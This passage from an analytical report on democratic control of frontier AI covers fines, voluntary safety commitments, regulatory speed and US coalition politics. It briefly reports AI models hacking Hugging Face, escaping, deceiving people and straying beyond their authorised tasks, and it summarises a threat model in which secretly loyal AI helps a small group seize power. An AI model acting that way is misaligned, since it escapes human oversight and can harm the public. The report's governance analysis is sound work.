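Together the rulings change how a hostile administration could weaken an AI law. Under Chevron, it could reinterpret an unclear word. That is harder now because a court's reading outlasts the administration, but it is easier to dismiss the person who enforces the law. Clear definitions don't protect against such a dismissal, though the deadlines and outside enforcers that Kornbluh proposes might. Neither ruling applies to state regulators, which answer to state constitutions and state courts, so a state law could keep working while federal enforcement lapsed.

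### How large a fine has to be

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or about ten and a half minutes' revenue. If the developer thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected cost of breaking the rules is $150 million in the EU and $100,000 in New York.

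In the earlier example, releasing a model a month early left its developer $100 million better off. An expected fine of $150 million would make waiting the better choice, unless the chance of being caught fell below about 7 per cent. New York's fine would be too small to change the decision even if the developer were certain to pay it.

The calculation slightly overstates the EU's deterrent because it assumes the maximum fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost would fall to $15 million and releasing early would be profitable again. The cap also depends on the previous year's turnover, so a developer whose revenue has tripled in a year faces a maximum fine of 1 per cent of its current revenue.

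The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the EU market can matter more than the fine. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from the EU, losing that market for a month would cost it more than $800 million. The Commission could also repeat or extend the withdrawal, whereas a company can treat a fine as a one-time expense.

The fines in California and New York are large enough to make developers publish their frameworks. Anyone can see when a developer has not published one, so the chance of being caught is close to 100 per cent. Writing the document costs far less than $1 million, and a developer gains little by refusing. But the fines are far too small to stop a profitable release that the developer's own framework forbids, and outsiders might never discover the violation.

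### The record of voluntary commitments

If developers reliably kept their promises, weak fines wouldn't matter much. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether they do by scoring 16 companies on the eight pledges that the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. On the pledge to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

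These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company might guard its weights very well but publish nothing about how, for fear of helping thieves. A zero therefore means the public has no evidence that the company kept its promise, which doesn't prove the company broke it. But this still makes it hard to rely on promises, because voters can't hold a company to a commitment if they can't tell whether it has kept it.

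At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and others joined later. Twelve had published one by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries such as aviation, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Those criteria are a hard test for a young industry, and the companies had not promised to meet them. Most companies kept their promise to publish a framework, but that promise was undemanding.

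New York's legislators reached a similar conclusion in the opening findings of the State Senate's bill. They credit the major developers with voluntarily making safety frameworks an industry practice, but add that some developers' information is inconsistent and insufficient. Legislators could therefore copy an existing practice and see where it fell short.

Two events in 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether control needs binding legal authority. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. No agency ordered the delay, and OpenAI must have lost sales because of it. This is the best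 recent evidence that a developer's own standards can stop a release.

The law may have contributed to this. OpenAI had good reasons to be careful, because its models had hacked Hugging Face a couple of months earlier, the Commission had begun using its new powers in August, and an unsafe release would have brought lawsuits. But OpenAI also set the standard and ran the tests. If it had released the model anyway, no American regulator could have overruled it on safety grounds, except through another improvised use of export controls.

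Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause is more discouraging (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Since 2023, the company had promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would do little good while less careful rivals carried on. That may be true, but it means the promise lasted until competition made it a disadvantage, which is when the public would have needed it. California's law had been in force for less than two months and did not prevent the change, because it too lets developers revise their frameworks.

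Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a developer of a model that poses systemic risk can offer to take safety measures while it is in talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then make the offer binding and end the case. This keeps the useful part of a voluntary commitment, which is the developer's knowledge of what will work, but the developer can't withdraw the promise when a rival releases a better model. If it breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen proceedings. The White House accord has no comparable procedure.

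Voluntary commitments can make developers safer, and they have spread practices that legislators might have taken years to devise. But they can't give the public control by themselves, because a developer can drop them.

### Indicators of missing authority

A statute's text can easily make legal authority look stronger than it is, so it helps to look for signs of weakness in how officials and companies behave.

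- The agency finds violations but never issues an order. A lack of orders alone proves little, because a regulator that everyone obeys doesn't need many. The telling case is a known violation followed by nothing.
- Companies ignore requests for information and pay no price. In the EU, Euractiv expects a second request before any fine. If a company ignores that one too and the Commission still does nothing, the power exists only on paper.
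- A developer can make its conduct lawful by editing its own document. The framework duties in California and New York largely fail this test.
- After an incident, officials and lawyers argue about whether the law applies at all. The dispute over the research exemption is an example, though a court could still settle it in the Commission's favour.
- Officials reach for a law written for another purpose, or negotiate privately, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026. They would have less reason to do so if they had a suitable power.
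- The largest possible fine is smaller than the profit from the violation, and the agency can't halt the model either.
- The agency settles for much less than it asked for because it expects to lose in court. Outsiders can sometimes see this by comparing its first demands with the final agreement.

An indicator can also give a false alarm soon after a law takes effect. The Commission had held its powers for only four months by December 2026, so the absence of a fine is weak evidence that binding authority is missing. The evidence would be stronger if the Commission found that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the Act and then closed the case without a fine, a binding commitment or a change to a model.

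## Whether democratic institutions can decide fast enough

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. A regulator with all the legal authority it needs can still lose control if its decisions take effect after the harm has happened.

### Why law tends to arrive late

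The "pacing problem" is the growing gap between technologies that change quickly and laws that change slowly. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) describes how this gap leaves regulators overseeing some problems under increasingly outdated rules and leaves other problems without meaningful oversight. In frontier AI, compute thresholds that miss newer models are an example of outdated rules, and laws that overlook a developer's internal use of models are an example of missing oversight.

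David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why starting earlier often fails. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are plain, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of cars, whose most serious problem, a British royal commission thought in the early 1900s, was the dust from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars did to air and cities, millions depended on driving.

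Part of the difficulty of acting later is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" and want it to continue. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, so AI is gaining such constituencies quickly. A bank that has rebuilt its customer service around a model will oppose an order to withdraw the model, even though the bank had no part in making it.

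Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct quickly and cheaply when they turn out badly. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

### The parts of response time

Response time has four parts. Detection lasts until somebody recognises the first sign of a problem, and reporting until the news reaches a body that can act on it. That body then makes a decision, and implementation lasts until the developer has done what the decision requires. Control is possible only if

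detection + reporting + decision + implementation < time left

where the time left runs until the harm happens or becomes too costly to undo, whichever comes first.

In the earlier example, a developer plans to release a model in 21 days that can break into hospital networks. Suppose its staff take four days to be sure of the test results and 15 days to report them. The regulator then decides in three days, and the developer needs one day to stop the launch. The total is 23 days, which is two days too long. If the regulator decided in one day instead of three, the total would be 21 days, with no time to spare. If the developer had to report within two days, the total would fall to ten. Most of the delay in this case comes from reporting, although political debate tends to concentrate on the decision.

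The time institutions have to act also depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the model's files for anyone to download, that time runs out on release day, because nobody can recall the copies. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, an order can still have some benefit weeks later.

Detection can be slow even for people with good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks later. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the delay probably did no harm. But a public body with less access would probably have needed longer, and a more dangerous model could have caused harm in the meantime.

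### How long public decisions take

EU institutions negotiated the AI Act for just under 32 months, from the Commission's proposal to a political agreement in December 2023. Legal checks, final votes and publication took almost eight months more, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year after that. The whole process took 63 months, the last 24 of them after the Act had become law. Companies that sell AI for certain high-risk uses have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, according to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026).

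In the United States, a federal agency usually drafts a rule, publishes it for comment, responds to the comments and then issues a final version. The White House reviews important rules during this process. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office traced 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. That doesn't include the time Congress takes to give an agency the authority to make the rule.

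Emergency measures can be much faster. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked Italian users the next day. It restored access in late April, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

Fast decisions usually depend on laws that legislators passed years earlier, after a slow process. The Italian authority could act within days because it already had the power under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took more than six years from proposal to application. The US order that suspended Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 also relied on an existing law.

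### How fast the models are improving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. If that pace continues, a two-year legislative process will span as much progress as a four-year process used to.

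The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main calculation gives a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

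*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results, one of the skills that could produce such an acceleration. Each model proposed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a fixed coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. The baseline was the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. A model that reaches the baseline score with half the computing time has a "compute multiplier" of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3. Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

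A measure that doubles every three months grows fourfold in six months and 256-fold in two years. The table gives the same calculation for both ends of Jaffe and Sherburn's 95 per cent confidence interval. It also includes a different measure they took on the same problems, which compares the model's final score with the expert's and ignores how much computing the model needed.

| Measure and doubling time | Growth in one month | Growth in six months | Growth in two years |
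|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, central estimate (3.0 months) | 1.3-fold | 4-fold | 256-fold |
| Compute multiplier, fast end (1.7 months) | 1.5-fold | 12-fold | about 18,000-fold |
| Compute multiplier, slow end (5.0 months) | 1.1-fold | 2.3-fold | 28-fold |
| Final score (14.6 months) | 1.05-fold | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |

The 256-fold figure is extrapolated from less than a year of models, and it probably can't hold on these problems. With a multiplier 256 times that of Opus 5.5, a model would match the expert's 40 hours of computing in about four minutes, but scoring a single attempt can take longer than that. The final score shows no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar split, with acceleration on three measures of capability and none on a fourth.

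The problems are also easier than real research in some ways, because each can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the drop could be due to chance with so few problems. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a newly invented component.

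The compute multiplier matters more to a legislator who worries about AI speeding up its own development, because it describes how much a developer can get out of its computers. For most other purposes, the quality of the final result matters more, and two years of threefold growth is much less frightening, though still enough to make a narrowly written rule obsolete.

### Which rules go out of date

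A duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies equally to a model and to a successor that is 256 times better by some measure, so the calculation overstates the problem for laws that consist mainly of general duties. A change in capability can still expose a gap in such a law. The AI Act's first draft sorted systems by intended use and had no chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators had to add one after ChatGPT appeared. But they wrote it broadly enough that it should not need replacing with each generation of models.

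The calculation describes fixed technical thresholds much better. Suppose a law imposes extra duties on any model with a compute multiplier above 10. On the recent trend, the best model would go from 2.3 to 10 in a little over six months, probably before the legislature had finished its hearings. Thresholds for training compute fail in the opposite direction. If developers learn each year to get the same ability from a third of the computing power, then after two years a model trained with about 10²⁵ operations could match one that needed 10²⁶ when the law passed, and it would escape the duties in California and New York.

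General duties also have a drawback. A developer can't be sure what "reduce serious risks" requires until somebody turns the duty into specific tests, and those tests go out of date even if the duty remains suitable.

### What European experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that asked European specialists how well regulation would keep up with technological change. The survey was a Policy Delphi, which runs in several rounds and is meant to bring out disagreements among experts and the reasons for them. The researchers used the first round's answers to design more concrete questions for the second. Of the 203 people they invited from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, and 12 of them took part in both.

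Eighteen of the 22 experts in the first round thought AI would probably develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. Almost all of them considered this undesirable. Their hopes and expectations also differed on other questions. For example, 86 per cent wanted strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, but only 28 per cent thought them likely.

The experts were also asked what would keep EU rules from going out of date, and 15 of 18 rated enough money and staff for enforcement as important. Fourteen said the same of updating the rules through secondary legislation. They gave lower ratings to two measures that the EU favours, a technology-neutral definition of AI and "sandboxes" where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. In answer to another question, 80 per cent disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate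 itself.

The panel was small and included at most three people from industry, which may explain some of its faith in regulation. It also answered before the Commission had any power over frontier models, so its forecast about speed is only a considered opinion. Its emphasis on enforcement is easier to support, because the experts had already seen the results of weak enforcement under the GDPR, a broad and durable law. Several of them criticised the Commission for that weak enforcement.

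### Deciding in advance

Legislators can save time by letting an executive body change a statute's numerical thresholds, subject to their veto, instead of negotiating a new law each time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, but lets the European Commission change that figure. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects within three months, which either can extend to six.

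This works best when elected representatives have already decided how much risk to accept and leave only the choice of tests to specialists. If the statute delegates both decisions, the regulator gains speed by deciding questions that voters never had a say in.

A regulator with the power to set standards may also fail to use it. Kornbluh proposes that default rules should apply when an agency misses a deadline. The US hazardous waste amendments of 1984 are a useful precedent. Congress distrusted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so it set deadlines in the statute for the agency to decide how companies must treat each group of wastes before burying them. If the EPA missed the final deadline for a group, companies could not bury those wastes at all.

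Companies normally gain when a regulator delays, but under the amendments delay could close the landfills, so waste producers needed the EPA to finish. It published its standards for solvents and dioxins in November 1986, a day before the deadline. For some later groups of waste, Congress had set a milder interim default, which let companies keep using landfills if they certified that no practical treatment existed. The EPA missed the deadline for some of those standards and completed them in May 1990, on the day the full ban would have begun.

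The EPA had to postpone some of the timetable's requirements because the country lacked treatment plants, and in 1992 a federal court struck down part of the last set of standards. Even so, the record compares well with that of ordinary deadlines. In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that only about 14 per cent of the deadlines in environmental statutes had been fully met.

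For AI, the default that applies when a regulator misses its deadline for setting standards would determine who benefits from delay. If developers could then follow their own standards, they would have a strong incentive to slow the regulator down with objections and lawsuits. If the default instead barred everyone from releasing models above a certain level of capability, developers would want the standards finished. But they would also lobby for standards that are easy to meet, as they would with a pause that ends once inspectors are in place, so someone outside the industry would need to check what a hurried regulator adopts.

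A law can also attach duties to a test result, so that they apply without a further decision. Liu suggests such triggers for workplace robots. For example, a review might start if robots' operating hours in a group of warehouses rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. Liu recommends outside checks and regular revision because companies may manipulate what they report.

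Triggers remove most of the decision time, but they depend heavily on the measurement. Suppose a law required round-the-clock inspectors once a model's compute multiplier passed 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its developer could argue that the model might be well below the threshold and a regulator could argue that it might be far above. The law has to state beforehand which figure counts. Acting on the upper end of the interval makes sense for a light duty, such as extra reporting, but legislators might want stronger evidence for a ban.

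### Regulators that use AI

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI systems will act much faster than human regulators can respond. They imagine a powerful company whose AI obtains permits for a huge construction project before the people the project would displace can object. They propose giving the public its own AI agents to negotiate quickly on its behalf.

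The agents would need to know what people value, and one way to find out is a method called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would pay attention to in making it. Participants then judge whether somebody in that situation would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another. Software combines the judgements into a graph and finds the values that people tend to consider wisest. In a trial about how ChatGPT should answer sensitive questions, 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and the outcome fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

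An AI representative would apply these values to cases nobody had asked about, and would give reasons people could audit. Edelman and colleagues criticise simpler systems that use voters' past preferences to predict what they would approve, for being unaccountable and for assuming that people don't change their minds. But they leave open how their own agents could stay legitimate when acting too fast for human oversight.

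Most regulators don't need to go that far. The AI Act took 63 months because of bargaining, legal checks and waiting periods, and a US rule takes four years for similar reasons. The hour an official needs to read and sign an order adds almost nothing to that. AI could save more time by sorting incident reports, comparing a developer's documents with its test results and summarising thousands of public comments, with officials still making the decisions. But officials would have to properly review what they sign, and Lazar and Pascal's warning that people supervise automation badly applies to regulators as much as to anyone else.

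### What slowness protects

Some delay is valuable. One of the Delphi experts pointed out that democratic decisions are slow because governments need to consult every group in society. Legislators learn from consultation whom a rule will hurt, and those people get a hearing, which may make them more willing to obey it. Delay also allows time for new evidence to emerge. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within a year, the AI Act would have come into force without its chapter on general-purpose models, and the EU would have had to start again after ChatGPT.

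This is a good defence of the 32 months of negotiation, but a weaker one of the two years that followed. Developers needed some of that time to prepare, and the AI Office needed some of it to hire staff, but throughout the last year developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. The EU could have hired and trained inspectors during the negotiations and given them their powers on the day the duties began. Enforcement would then have started a year earlier, with no less time for debate.

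When there isn't time to debate first, a government can issue an emergency order with an expiry date and debate it afterwards. Under American drug law, for example, the Drug Enforcement Administration can temporarily ban a new substance that poses an imminent hazard, after 30 days' notice. The ban ends after two years, or three if the agency is working on a permanent one. In February 2018 the agency banned a whole family of fentanyl-like drugs this way. Congress had to vote to keep the ban in place, and extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2025. Two years would be far too long for an untested order about AI, but it would still make sense to let an official act first and make elected representatives take responsibility later.

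### Emergency powers and their abuse

An expiry date does little to limit an order if the official who issued it can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have kept extending the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

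Emergency powers over AI carry another danger, because rulers with very capable AI might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how a small group could use AI to seize power without that cooperation. The AI systems might be built to obey one leader, or somebody might have secretly made them loyal. The group might also gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning or hacking.

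A badly designed shutdown power could create that exclusive access. It might let a president switch off every private frontier model in an emergency while the government's own models kept running. Even if the order were a sincere response to a dangerous model, the executive would have abilities that no court, newspaper or opposition party could match until the order ended.

Several limits would make an emergency power to stop AI models much harder to abuse. The law could let officials stop a model but not take it over, and could apply the same safety test to models that the government uses. Officials could have to send their reasons and evidence to a court and to legislators of all parties within a day. The order could lapse after 30 days unless the legislature voted to continue it, and the law could bar officials from reissuing it on the same evidence. The drawback is that a legislature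 that was deadlocked or in recess might let a justified order lapse. Officials could still issue another order if new evidence appeared, whereas a leader who has used an emergency to escape the next election is very hard to remove.

These limits would barely slow an emergency order, because most apply after it takes effect. Democratic checks conflict with fast action mainly when the law requires every check to be completed before the government acts.

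### Indicators that decisions come too late

Liu divides delay into three lags that outsiders can measure. Observational lag is the time until effects become reliably visible, institutional lag is the time from a verified sign to a substantive response, and distributive lag is the time until help reaches the people affected. Liu developed these measures for robots, but with small changes they also suit frontier models.

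- Months pass between a verified sign and a substantive response. Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers real support. Statements and preliminary consultations don't stop the clock. By that standard, the EU's response to the summer's AI escapes was arguably still incomplete in early December 2026, because the Commission had demanded information but had not opened formal proceedings.
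- Reports arrive quickly but cover little. A regulator that hears about every incident within a day has a serious observational lag if only a tenth of incidents are reportable.
- The model is gone before the decision. If developers have usually replaced a model by the time a regulator rules on it, the ruling can punish them but can't prevent the harm.
- A threshold no longer separates anything. It may cover every new model, including harmless ones, or miss models that are as capable as those it was written for.
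- A statutory deadline passes and nothing changes for the companies. They then have no reason to want the regulator to finish.
- Officials renew an emergency order again and again without a vote in the legislature. The government is acting fast, but elected representatives are no longer deciding.
- Help comes after people have already borne the loss. If a hospital recovers from an AI-assisted attack at its own expense and the public support arrives a year later, the distributive lag was too long, however quickly the regulator acted against the developer.

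A regulator's average response time can hide the failures that matter most. If it settles nineteen routine cases in a day each and takes a year over the twentieth, its average is about 19 days. If the twentieth case was the hospital-hacking model, due for release in three weeks, the average would look just fast enough, but the order would come eleven months late.

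## Whether a domestic coalition can pass rules and keep them

Even an agency that has strong powers and acts within days can lose those powers after the next election. Legislators have to pass the rules, then defend them after the incident that prompted them has left the news. By December 2026, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but Congress had passed no statute that lets a regulator stop a dangerous model.

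### Why a popular rule can fail

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety law would cost six developers $100 million each and save 330 million Americans $10 each. The public would gain $3.3 billion and the developers would lose $600 million. But a developer can sensibly spend several million dollars on lobbyists to save $100 million, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon campaigning for $10, especially as they would get the money anyway if other people campaigned successfully.

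In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who bears the burden and who benefits. When a few companies bear the burden and everybody benefits a little, a law usually needs somebody to take up the public's cause, often with the help of a scandal. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics". American car safety law is the classic case. Ralph Nader published a book about dangerous cars in 1965, General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and Congress passed a safety law in 1966.

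AI only partly fits the pattern. The companies are divided, since Anthropic funds groups that want regulation. The harms of a data centre, such as noise and higher electricity bills, also fall mostly on its neighbours, so Olson would expect them to organise well.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik found that reforms last when they change who has power and what people have invested in. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 ended many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the groups that wanted tax breaks stayed as strong as before, and Congress gradually brought many back. Airline deregulation lasted much better. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks around the new freedom, so few people had both the means and the motive to restore the old system.

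On this theory, an AI law is most likely to last when an organised group would lose money if it were repealed. Such groups would include auditing firms and developers that have already paid to comply and don't want rivals to undercut them by avoiding that expense. Their support would not prove that the law worked, because auditors would also defend audits that were useless.

### Five hurdles in a row

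A federal AI bill normally has to get through a committee, pass the House, find 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, survive negotiations between the two chambers and get the president's signature. If its chance at each stage is 0.8 and the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. A bill can be the favourite at every stage and still probably fail.

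In practice, a bill's chances at different stages are linked, and this usually helps it pass. Suppose the chance of passing each stage is 0.98 when the political mood is good and 0.62 when it is bad, and the two moods are equally likely. The average chance per stage is still 0.8, but the chance of passing every stage rises to about one in two, because a bill that gets through committee in a good mood tends to get through the remaining stages too.

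A concession can help a bill at one stage and hurt it at another. Overriding state laws, for example, might win Republican votes in the Senate but lose Democratic ones in the House. Opponents can also concentrate on the weakest stage. If they cut the bill's chance of passing that stage to 30 per cent, its overall chance falls to about 12 per cent, even if it is popular at the other stages.

Senators can skip most of the delay by asking for unanimous consent, but then a single objection stops the bill. In December 2023, Senator Ted Cruz objected to a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have denied AI companies the immunity websites have for what their users post.

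Once a law exists, the hurdles that make bills hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. A repeal bill with an even chance at each of five stages has about a 3 per cent chance overall. This is one reason opponents often target a law's budget instead. Congress has to fund most agencies every year, so an agency can lose money simply because legislators fail to agree.

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). From January, a bill that Democrats favour should therefore get through committees and the House more easily. It will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

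### What the polls measure

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI. In the same poll, 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The article gives neither the exact questions nor the sample. The mention of data centres may explain why the more drastic measure was more popular, since someone worried about their electricity bill could support the pause without having any opinion about frontier models.

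Wording also affects how partisan the issue looks. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats favoured regulating AI. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how much the government had done, 77 per cent of Democrats and only 53 per cent of Republicans answered "too little". Respondents to the second question were judging a government run by Republicans, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

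Some poll questions are leading. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Few people would want a candidate who ignored large risks, so this result is weak evidence of how voters weigh AI's risks against its benefits.

More specific poll questions are a better guide to what a bill could contain. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. Star-Telegram reports that 68 per cent were in favour, including 64 per cent of Republicans. Support also seems to hold when a question mentions a trade-off. Austin cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86 per cent backed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

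*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. In Washington, competition with China is one of the main arguments against regulation, so it may persuade officials more than voters.

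Whether people vote on AI is less clear. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) also reports that economics was voters' top concern. A legislator who opposes a popular AI bill can therefore expect many of the constituents who disagree to vote on other issues.

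### Money in the midterms

Most of the money came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table is based on Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*.

| Network | Main sources of money | What it wants | Contested general elections, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three |
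| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a liability for any candidate who takes it | All of their targets lost |

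Gage puts total spending on federal candidates at $72.3 million, of which supporters of regulation spent $44.4 million and the pro-industry side spent $27.9 million. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account of industry buying elections. But these figures omit some money. Leading the Future and its affiliates said by April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of that money went to state politics, including a committee that supported a candidate for governor of Florida, as WYSU (2026) reports.

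The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters punished Bores for wanting regulation.

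After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. A committee that backs safe candidates can advertise a high win rate without having changed anything. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods the AI committees copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

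Crediting the pro-regulation groups with every defeat of a candidate they opposed would be just as misleading. Nearly all their targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and their results split largely along party lines. That suggests the swing to the Democrats mattered more than money or AI policy.

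Election results may also not show the main effect of the money. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White argues that the committees mainly want to send a message to other candidates who are considering a position on AI. A legislator might weaken a bill to avoid a $5 million advertising campaign, even if the campaign never runs. The advertisements need not mention AI. Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from Leading the Future's Republican arm that promoted a congressional candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to technology investment to "defeat China". Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it will return in 2028, though its record in November should make the threat less frightening.

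### What Congress has and hasn't agreed on

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that 17 Republican governors and officials from both parties had opposed the moratorium. The vote shows how broad a coalition can be when it only has to stop something, but it is much weaker evidence of support for new federal rules. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to strike it, was worried about losing laws that protect children and musicians. Neither senator had endorsed a government power to block frontier models.

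The defeat didn't end efforts to override state AI laws either. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and preemption returned to Congress the following June in the draft Great American AI Act.

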